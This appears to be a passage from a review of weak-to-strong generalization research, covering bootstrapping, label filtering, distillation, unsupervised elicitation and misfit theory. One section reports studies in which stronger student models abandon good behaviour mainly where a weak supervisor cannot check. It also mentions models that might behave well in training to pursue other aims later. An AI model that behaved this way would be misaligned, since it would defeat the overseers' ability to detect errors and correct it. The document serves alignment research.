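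Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The weak supervisor labels examples for a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for a still larger one, and so on. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor with a PGR of 5%, it reaches 23%. If each of three smaller steps has a PGR of 40%, the models reach about 28%, 41% and 56%. Assuming the same PGR at every step is optimistic, because the gap between each model's labels and the next model's ceiling widens, so later steps may recover a smaller share of it.

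Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess with two intermediate models, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. In early tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense, because a wide gap between supervisor and student had not lowered the PGR on those tasks. Burns and colleagues leave open whether repeated training on model labels leads to "model collapse", the gradual loss of quality that other researchers have found when models learn from model-written text.

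For reward modelling, the researchers tried to make the relevant knowledge more prominent before using any labels by training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. They included the worst-rated responses and ignored the human preferences. This unsupervised fine-tuning raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though it also raised the ceiling. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, interprets this step as concentrating the student on the task's kind of input. When the researchers also used reference labels to stop training at the best moment, the PGR reached 30% to 40%. But people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may have learned from them what a good response looks like.

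A developer would have to choose among these methods without reference labels, and each method worked well on only one kind of task. Burns and colleagues used reference labels to make their choices, but for the language tasks they tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. Testing on GPT-4 and the held-out tasks protects well against overfitting the confidence loss to a few datasets. However, the median of nearly 80% covers all 22 datasets, including those used for tuning. The researchers also had little success with at least half a dozen other techniques, such as averaging the model's weights over training, limiting how much fine-tuning could change them, and training for consistent answers to rephrased questions. They did not tune these fully, so some might still work.

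### A replication with open models

Few outsiders could check these results directly, because neither the smaller GPT-4 models nor the ChatGPT data were public. EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not require OpenAI's models or two models from the same developer.

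Attempts to strengthen the effect were much less successful. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). This doesn't contradict the original result, because by EleutherAI's estimate the models correspond to sizes at which the confidence loss had made little difference for Burns and colleagues too. Two related methods, penalising the student for being unsure and training it only on examples where it was still unsure, did no better.

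EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, the copy learns from better labels than the student did. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI notes that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever pattern is most natural for it, even one unrelated to the task. The confidence loss carries a similar risk, since it reinforces the student's confident predictions whether they are right or wrong.

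EleutherAI trained probes on Llama's internal activations using the weak labels, then used the probes to answer the test questions, replace the labels or remove suspicious ones. These methods beat plain training on a few datasets but did poorly on many others.

EleutherAI infers from these failures that plain training may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, whenever a student still falls short of its ceiling, the ceiling model must have learned something new from the reference labels. A PGR below 100% would then partly reflect knowledge the student lacks, which no elicitation method could supply.

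The weak labels may also contain knowledge that the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. The supervisor is a small model fine-tuned for the task, so it may be right on some questions where the more capable student is wrong. The paper therefore views the gain as the result of combining the two models' complementary knowledge. It studied 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. If this view is right, a supervisor whose knowledge differs from the student's is more useful than an equally accurate one with the same knowledge as the student.

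### Human errors may be easier to imitate

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic, because a future student could fit every label by predicting what its human supervisor would say. They tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then fit the labels perfectly by repeating the verdict.

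| Average PGR on language tasks | Original questions | Questions with the verdict added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 20% | 0.2% |
| Confidence loss | About 80% | 4.6% |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but almost all of its average benefit disappeared. This test is close to a worst case, because no real supervisor's opinion would be so easy for the strong model to identify. Still, the large gains on the original questions depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to imitate.

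In a less artificial test, the researchers kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. They flipped the reference labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, random questions, or questions on which the ceiling model was especially sure or unsure. The PGR differed greatly between these sets of labels. Students learned to get the longest questions wrong much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes, presumably because length is an easy pattern to recognise. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Human mistakes are also partly predictable, for example when people prefer long or flattering answers, so the results with length may be more relevant than those with random errors.

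Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having human supervisors who are weak at the task, such as third-graders, label data for the strongest models. The labels would then contain human errors instead of a small model's, but children's mistakes may not resemble those of an expert supervising a more capable machine.

### Answers in the pretraining data

Some of the students' success may come from answers they had read, since the GPT-4 pretraining data very likely included simple science questions similar to those in the test. Burns and colleagues expect it would be harder to elicit knowledge that a model learned only indirectly, for example by trial and error in reinforcement learning.

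The researchers answered this with an experiment on image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were networks pretrained with DINO, a method for learning to represent images without labels. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
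|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. As in chess, the more capable student had higher accuracy but lower PGR. The test is reassuring about leaked labels but less so about knowledge beyond the human level, because people can easily see whether a photograph shows a dog, and the categories correspond to visible differences that a network has to represent anyway. The difference between a safe research plan and an unsafe one may be less distinct.

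Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how much pretraining a student needs to beat its supervisor. They used copies of two open models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, labelled by a model with about one billion parameters. The earliest copies, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Later copies did beat them, and accuracy rose with further pretraining before levelling off.

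The gain therefore depends on what the student has already learned and not just on its size, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts. However, the experiment can't show whether the gain comes from general understanding or from human answers that the student has read, because both increase during pretraining. It also covers only two kinds of preference data and no mathematics or programming.

Yao and colleagues also found that a copy's later success depended on how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from its internal activity. On the harmlessness data, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in success among the Pythia copies. But their students were themselves linear classifiers on top of an unchanged network, so a strong relationship was almost inevitable. Burns and colleagues' earlier result is more informative because they fine-tuned the whole student. A probe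 trained on reference labels was on average 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on a model fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on reference labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the network, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

### Good behaviour only where the supervisor can check

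An average over all questions can hide a student that does well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. The simplest cause is that skill on easy questions doesn't carry over to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well. So even if a supervisor labels every easy case correctly, the student may still do badly on hard ones.

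A more worrying possibility is that the student gives up good behaviour specifically where the supervisor would not notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this in models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless responses, while a second goal pulled the student in another direction. In the more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 human preferences for helpful responses, which can conflict with harmlessness. The researchers then collected the cases that the student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. They defined a deception score:

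cases lost where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one does not / all cases lost.

A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on reference labels, it gives the correct choice a probability of at least 75%. If the student loses 100 correct answers because of the second goal, and 40 of them are answers that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.4.

In the experiments with reward models, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The score rose with the gap between student and supervisor. The pattern also appeared when the student received only the supervisor's choices, without probabilities, as it would with most human labels.

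"Deception" is a strong word for this result. If only the strong model knows the answer in 40% of test cases, a score of 0.4 means that the losses are spread evenly. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such cases. They conclude that stronger students probably have a greater tendency to deceive. But the quality of the labels may be enough to explain the result. Where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its labels are low-confidence or wrong, so they do little to counter a competing goal. The student would then misbehave in exactly those cases without any representation of what its supervisor knows. This would also explain why training only on confident, correct labels didn't help, since that leaves the cases the supervisor doesn't know without labels.

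Under either explanation, the supervisor would be least likely to notice the failures caused by the second goal. Bootstrapping consistently reduced the score when Mistral 7B was the final student, perhaps because an intermediate model knows some answers that the weak model doesn't, but much of the problem remained. Without a second goal, the students also made mistakes in these areas, but the researchers could not tell whether wrong labels explained all of them.

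None of these experiments involves a student that deliberately behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other aim later. Burns and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that pretrained models will be very capable but have no long-term goals of their own, and so no reason to deceive a supervisor. They list this among the assumptions researchers still need to test.

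## Later methods for choosing, filtering and replacing weak labels

In the basic weak-to-strong experiment, the student trains on every label its supervisor produces, right or wrong. Researchers have since tried keeping only the labels that are probably right, asking the weak model for something other than a label, using correct labels for easier problems, and doing without a supervisor. Several of these methods use information about correct answers, such as a set of labelled questions or a program that checks results. A developer would not have this information for work that nobody can check, so good results from methods that depend on it mean less.

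### Keeping the labels that are probably right

The simplest filter relies on the weak model's consistency. Shi and colleagues, whose method reached a PGR of 120% on GSM8K, had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each maths question ten times. They used the most common answer as the label and kept it only if enough of the ten attempts agreed. Llama 3 70B scored 80.3% after training on the remaining labels, compared with 75.2% without the filter.

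A strict filter also removes hard questions, because the weak model answers them inconsistently. On MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, the average level of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as Shi and colleagues tightened the filter. The labels became more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse. The researchers therefore had the trained student answer the discarded questions, filtered its answers in the same way, and trained a fresh copy of the 70B model on both filtered sets. This added 1.2 points on GSM8K, which is only about one standard error on a test of 1,319 questions and comes from the best of several thresholds. However, the second stage also helped slightly with a DeepSeek model and on MATH.

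A weak model can also be consistently wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, therefore trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The method has four steps:

1. The weak model, or teacher, answers questions for which the researchers have the correct answers.
2. The small network receives the activity of the teacher's last layer at the end of each answer, and learns to predict whether the answer is correct.
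3. The teacher answers new questions, and the network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, the researchers trained the predictor on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests. For maths, they trained it on MATH, applied it to a different collection of problems, and tested the students on AIME, a difficult competition for American school students. For chess, both sets of puzzles came from the same collection. The student's training set was the same size in every comparison.

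| Student and task | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Teacher's most confident labels | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
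| Qwen3-14B, chess | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The trust function always beat random selection, but its advantage varied widely. On general knowledge, it helped OLMo2-13B a lot, while randomly selected weak labels barely helped. On maths, randomly selected weak labels raised Qwen3-8B's score by 7.1 points, and the trust function added another 0.6. On chess, OLMo2-13B still scored 13 points lower with the trust function than when trained on correct labels, so the paper's phrase "near-lossless" does not fit every case.

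Training on correct labels raises the student's accuracy above its level before training, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the share of this gain that each method recovers. For Qwen3-14B on general knowledge, the share is 87% with random weak labels and 101% with the trust function. The PGR, which is measured from the teacher's accuracy instead, would be 0.97 and 1.00. It hardly distinguishes the two methods because the student was far better than its teacher before any training.

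For Qwen3-14B on chess, filtered weak labels worked better than correct ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. Replacing the teacher's moves on those puzzles with the correct ones gave the student a score of 43.6%, almost the same as before. A developer with correct labels could choose the same puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but this does not explain the result, because weak labels for random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

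The researchers also trained a chain of students on chess puzzles, a method that resembles bootstrapping with a filter at every step. Each trained student taught the next larger model, from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B. The last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly and 39.1% after a chain without the filter. They used chess because there were enough puzzles to train both the predictors and the successive students.

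This need for labelled data weakens the claim, especially for chess. In a separate test, the predictor scored a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labelled puzzles, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. A developer with 50,000 correctly labelled puzzles could train the student on them directly, but the main comparisons do not include a student trained on the predictor's own data. The results on general knowledge and maths are more relevant to weak supervision, because the predictor worked on tests for which it had seen no labels. It still needed labelled questions in the same format, and became less reliable when the researchers moved it between multiple-choice questions and chess. To use the method on work that nobody can check, a developer would have to get labels from similar enough work that people can check. The method also needs access to the supervisor's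 internal activity, which rules out human supervisors.

A developer must also decide how high a trust score has to be. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a small labelled sample of the target questions. If n sampled answers score above a given threshold and a share r of them is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

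With 500 answers, 4% of them wrong, and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.04 + 0.055, or 9.5%. This guarantee is useful, but it requires correct labels, which were assumed to be unavailable for this kind of question.

### Agreement between several supervisors

Another way to judge a label is to check whether different supervisors agree on it. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to train a reward model that scores each step of a biological argument, for example an argument about whether switching off one gene will affect another. The supervisors are several prompts to a language model and several sets of trial continuations, and each judges a step right or wrong. The first measure of reliability is one minus the variance of these judgements, so four votes against one give 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The second is the average of this value over the 20 most similar steps in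 other arguments. A step on which the supervisors agree may still be doubtful if they disagree about similar steps. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labelled steps. But the supervisors knew the correct final answer when they judged the steps, and neither measure can detect a mistake that all the supervisors make.

Unfamiliar data can make such mistakes more common. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, published in 2025, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues had weak models label data unlike the data they had been trained on. Plain training on these labels often left the strong student worse than its supervisors (a negative PGR). Their method, RAVEN, combines several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. They report that RAVEN did over 30% better than the alternatives on shifted data and gave more weight to the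 more accurate weak models. The failure of plain training is the more important finding. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves will mostly have learned from problems they could solve, so this kind of shift is likely.

### Critiques instead of labels

A weak model that cannot solve a problem may still identify a condition that a solution ignores. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, therefore had the weak model write critiques for the strong model rather than for a human judge. They first tried this without training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

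Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) as the strong model and Phi-4-mini as the critic. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Jin and colleagues put more weight on the share of science questions that the model got right at least once in 16 attempts, which rose more, from 83.8% to 90.4%. But these questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A critique that only made the model change its answer would therefore raise this figure too.

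Some of the gain on IFEval may also come from having a second try. The researchers picked critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and gave them to the model for all 16 attempts. The model still satisfied 88.0% of the prompts at least once, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with the ordinary critiques. The experiment did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of the critique from that of the second try.

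The training method, on-policy critique distillation, is meant to make the model do unaided what it does after reading a critique. Distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities for the next token, and "on-policy" means that it does so on text the student wrote itself. Here teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher has the critique in its prompt. In each round:

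1. The strong model writes eight answers to every question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model, without the critique, learns to match the probabilities it assigns when it has the critique.

Suppose a proof omits the case n = 0, and the critique is to check boundary cases. The model might give "However" a 40% chance of being the next word when it sees the critique, and 5% when it doesn't. Training then moves the 5% towards 40%, and likewise moves the probability of every other word in the answer towards its value with the critique.

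On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. The result on science questions was much weaker. Using critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, but fell back to 39.3% after ten. The validation set had 121 questions, and Jin and colleagues highlight the best checkpoint. They compare the trained model only with its starting point, so PGR can't be calculated because there is no strong ceiling.

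The third step also effectively uses an outcome reward, because a person or program has to determine whether the revised answer is correct. A developer who can check that could train the model directly on its correct answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that weak critiques can contain useful guidance, but not that they can replace a reliable check. The obvious next test would be to drop the outcome check and keep only the judgement of the critique's relevance.

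### Transferring what a weak model learned

A weak model can also help by being trained first. Many developers now use outcome rewards to teach models to reason. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one and rewards the model if they match. Training a large model this way takes a lot of computation because the model has to write very many attempts. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model this way and then transferred the resulting change to a larger one.

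If the larger model simply imitated the small one, it could lose abilities that the small one lacks. Feng and colleagues instead compare the small model before and after reinforcement learning. For an answer y to a question x, they calculate

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x),

where π is the probability that the small model writes the answer. The value is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The student's reward is Δ, minus a penalty with weight α for moving away from its original behaviour.

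There is a mathematical reason to treat Δ as a reward. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

π_after(y | x) ∝ π_before(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where r is the reward. Taking logarithms shows that Δ equals r/β minus a constant that is the same for all answers to a question. So the two versions of the small model together contain the reward that trained it, at least if training came close to this ideal. In the same idealised setting, the student ends up with

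π_student(y | x) ∝ π_original(y | x) × (π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x))^(1/α).

Suppose a solution can continue either by checking the last step or by stating the answer. Training raised the small model's probability of checking from 10% to 20%, while the larger model already checks 30% of the time. Training the larger model to imitate the small one would lower its probability of checking to 20%. With α = 1, the new method instead multiplies the larger model's 30% probability of checking by 20/10 and its 70% probability of answering by 80/90. After rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 100%, the larger model checks 49% of the time.

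The experiments are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 28.5% to 51.3%. A related seven-billion-parameter model started at 56.7%. Training it to imitate the improved small model lowered its score to about 50%, while transferring the change that reinforcement learning had made in the small model raised it to 63.1%. Transfer also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about four hours on eight processors. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and 320 hours for the larger one.

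The method's settings must be chosen carefully. If the student writes something that the small model would almost never write, both probabilities are tiny and their ratio is mostly noise. The best penalty strength differed between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not reliably mean better answers. Training on longer answers moved the student further in the small model's direction but made it less accurate (45.6% instead of 48.8%). Without reference labels, a developer would have trouble noticing either problem.

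Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, generalised the idea to any two small models, one better than the other. For each possible next token, they add the difference between the two models' raw scores to the score from the student's original version, then train the student to match the result. They tried three pairs of small models with Qwen3-8B as the student.

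| Source of the difference | Correct answers needed | Maths, average | Code, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | – | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | Outcome rewards for the 4B model | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with a correct and a wrong hint | A reference solution to each problem | 18.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B | None | 23.0% | 58.8% |

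The first pair showed by far the largest gain, but its supervisor was not weak. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 48.8% on maths, almost three times the student's score. The student also had room to improve because the researchers ran it in a mode without long reasoning. It started at 26.1% on the 2024 AIME problems, whereas the smaller Qwen3-4B started at 72.5% in the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

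The last pair is the real test of weak supervision, since both models were worse than the student and nobody supplied correct answers for the transfer. The student gained 6.0 points on maths and 1.2 on code. The gains are modest, and the largest was on a single maths competition, but they came from models that anyone can download. It is less clear what the difference between the two models represents. The student would learn whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including mistakes that become more common with size.

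*Direct On-Policy Distillation* needs no correct answers while the student trains, as a follow-up, *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), confirms. But *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026), which also builds on the method, describes the small model's training as reinforcement learning on outcomes, so correct answers are used before the transfer begins. A related method, OPRD, even uses a checking program while the student trains, according to *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). These methods save computation on problems with checkable answers. They would help with uncheckable problems only if a change learned on checkable ones also improved performance on uncheckable ones, which mathematics and programming tests cannot show.

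Liang and colleagues train a small model and leave the student, a larger model, frozen. During training, the small model takes turns reasoning with a frozen copy of itself and is rewarded for correct final answers. It is then paired with the student, which writes the final answer. On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, this raised the best accuracy of the large model Inkling from 78.1% to 81.6%. It also improved models from other developers by up to 17.7 points, but the paired models were forced to give a final answer when they reached the reasoning limit, while a model working alone had to finish unprompted. Results with small Qwen models were mixed. The method depends on outcome rewards as much as the others do.

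### Correct labels for easier problems

People can often label easy problems correctly even if they cannot judge hard ones, so a developer could train the student only on easy problems and rely on it to generalise to hard ones. Burns and colleagues had found that this failed on the hardest chess puzzles. Hase, Bansal and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They took four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects, and sorted the questions by difficulty, using measures such as school grade. They then trained open models with up to 70 billion parameters on the easy questions and tested them on the hard ones.

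Models trained on easy questions often did about as well as models trained on hard ones. Compared with using no labels, training on easy questions typically gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions gave. Easy questions could be the better choice, because labels for hard questions are more expensive and contain more mistakes. As with the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, the labels probably elicited knowledge that the models already had.

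Sun, Yu and colleagues applied the idea to the evaluator in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, also from 2024. They trained a reward model on human labels for MATH problems of levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. This assumes that skill at judging solutions carries over to harder problems better than skill at writing them. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on a test covering all levels when the reward model helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. A seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with such a reward model scored 34.0%.

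A weak supervisor could provide these labels, unlike the outcome rewards above. It is unclear whether the hard cases differ from the easy ones only in difficulty. A level 5 problem uses the same algebra as a level 2 problem, with more steps. But a model may also behave worse where people cannot check its work, which is the failure that Yang and colleagues looked for. Easy examples cannot reveal this failure.

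### Labels without a supervisor

If a strong model already has the relevant knowledge, it may be possible to find the right labels without asking anyone. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, published in 2025. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set a score,

score = α × Σ log P(label i | question i, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions,

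where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can if they all follow one concept it understands. On its own, this would favor labelling every statement "true", because nothing is easier to predict. The second part prevents this. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct, and if answer A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

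There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels and adds or changes one at a time. At each step, it chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and, early on, sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

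The researchers tested the method on checking solutions to grade-school maths, recognising common misconceptions, and judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Models trained with it did as well as models trained on the reference labels, and better than models trained on labels from crowdworkers. People can guess an author's gender from a blog post about 60% of the time, while the method was right about 80% of the time. The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both the reward model and the assistant did better than versions trained with human labels.

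The results are strong for a method that uses no external labels, but the method can only find a concept that the model already has and that stands out. When the researchers chose an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems suggests this rule over any other. The method also needs many examples in the prompt at once, which is a problem for long documents.

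A more serious difficulty is that the search may find a concept other than truth. Labels based on what most people believe, or on what a particular kind of supervisor would approve, can be just as consistent and as easy for a model to predict as true ones. The contradiction rules do not exclude such labels, since a popular misconception need not contradict itself. On the tests above, the researchers could check that the search had found the intended concept by comparing the labels with reference answers. Questions beyond human knowledge have no reference answers, so a high score would show only that the model had found some consistent way of answering.

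## Theory of when a student can outperform its supervisor

Training rewards a student for copying its supervisor, but to outperform the supervisor, the student must disagree with it, mostly where it is wrong. Theorists have looked for conditions under which this happens. The student may fail to copy its supervisor because of the functions it can learn, how the data is arranged, where training starts, or the number of labels. Most of the results concern models simple enough for exact calculation, such as linear regression. They show what could cause the gains in language models, but don't establish which cause is responsible.

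### The misfit bound

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a simple guarantee for tasks whose answer is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. The student is typically a frozen pretrained network with a new final layer. The network turns each input into a list of features, and training adjusts the weights the final layer uses to add them up.

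Let f be the true answers, w the weak supervisor's and s the trained student's, and write d(a, b) for the average squared difference between a and b. The misfit, d(s, w), is how far the student remains from its labels after training. The result is

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w).

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

The guarantee assumes that the student finds the best fit to the labels among all the functions it can learn, and that the truth is one of these functions. The set of functions must also be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is in the set too. Linear functions meet this condition. The supervisor can be any function at all. The proof has four steps:

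1. Split the supervisor's error, w − f, into (w − s) + (s − f). Squaring and averaging gives d(w, f) = d(s, w) + d(s, f) + 2c, where c is the average of (w − s)(s − f). The bound holds if c is not negative.
2. Move the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. Because the set is convex and contains both, the student could have learned this function too.
3. The moved function's squared distance from the labels is d(s, w) + 2tc + t²d(s, f).
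4. Since s is already the best fit, this distance can't be smaller than d(s, w). If c were negative, it would be smaller for a small enough t, because t² shrinks faster than t. So c is zero or positive.

Geometrically, the lines from s to w and from s to f meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the bound is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. For a student with linear functions, c is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

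Suppose a weak model grades essays with an error of 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from overrating long essays and 0.10 from an unrelated quirk in how it reads punctuation. A student is trained on these grades, and its features include essay length but nothing that corresponds to the quirk. It learns to overrate long essays but doesn't learn the quirk, so its error is 0.15. The student's gain of 0.10 is the part of the supervisor's error that it can't express. If it could express both parts, it would copy both. This fits Burns and colleagues' experiment with linear classifiers, in which the student had all of the supervisor's features and was not much more accurate than the supervisor.

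A developer can measure the misfit without reference labels, but it indicates a gain only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues instead had the less capable model learn from the more capable one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. A misfit of 0.10 may therefore mean either that the student avoided the supervisor's mistakes or that it failed to learn the supervisor's correct answers.

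A more general version of the theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on a limited number of labels. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, the bound rises by an amount proportional to √ε. For ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.1, equal to the misfit in the example. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

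In simulations with small networks, the student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equalled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also used three datasets of molecular properties, where a 12-layer pretrained student learned from two-layer supervisors with far less pretraining. To choose among the students, they subtracted the misfit from each supervisor's error and took the student with the lowest result. On one dataset, this picked the best of eight students. However, that student's error was 1.07, while its supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90. The other seven students also did worse than this simple bound, so the extra terms were evidently not negligible. The selection rule also requires reference labels to measure each supervisor's error.

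Fine-tuned language models may break several of the assumptions. Burns and colleagues usually trained the whole network, and a single network generally can't reproduce the average of two same-sized networks' predictions, so the set of possible students is not convex. They also trained classifiers with cross-entropy, for which the original theorem doesn't hold. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy and related measures of error. For sets that are not convex, the paper lets the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows, but developers normally train only one model.

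A more serious difficulty is that a large model can probably fit most of its supervisor's mistakes when all its weights are trained. The misfit is then small, so the bound guarantees almost no improvement over the supervisor. The bound also applies to the student that fits the labels best, whereas Burns and colleagues often got their best students earlier in training.

### Wrong labels outvoted by their neighbours

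A student capable of learning its supervisor's mistake may still avoid it if the labels of similar examples contradict it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies students that learn from pseudolabels, which are labels from a cheap source such as a keyword rule or a language model. Some pseudolabels are wrong, and some examples have no pseudolabel. The paper distinguishes two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the pseudolabels it learned from. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on the kinds of example that the source left unlabelled.

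Suppose ten product reviews make the same complaint in slightly different words. A keyword rule labels eight of them negative, skips one, and labels "Great, it broke on day one" positive because of the first word. A student that gives close paraphrases the same answer will label all ten alike. Negative fits the rule's labels best, because it contradicts only one of them, while positive contradicts eight. Negative is also right for all ten reviews, so the student corrects the rule's wrong label and correctly labels the review the rule skipped.

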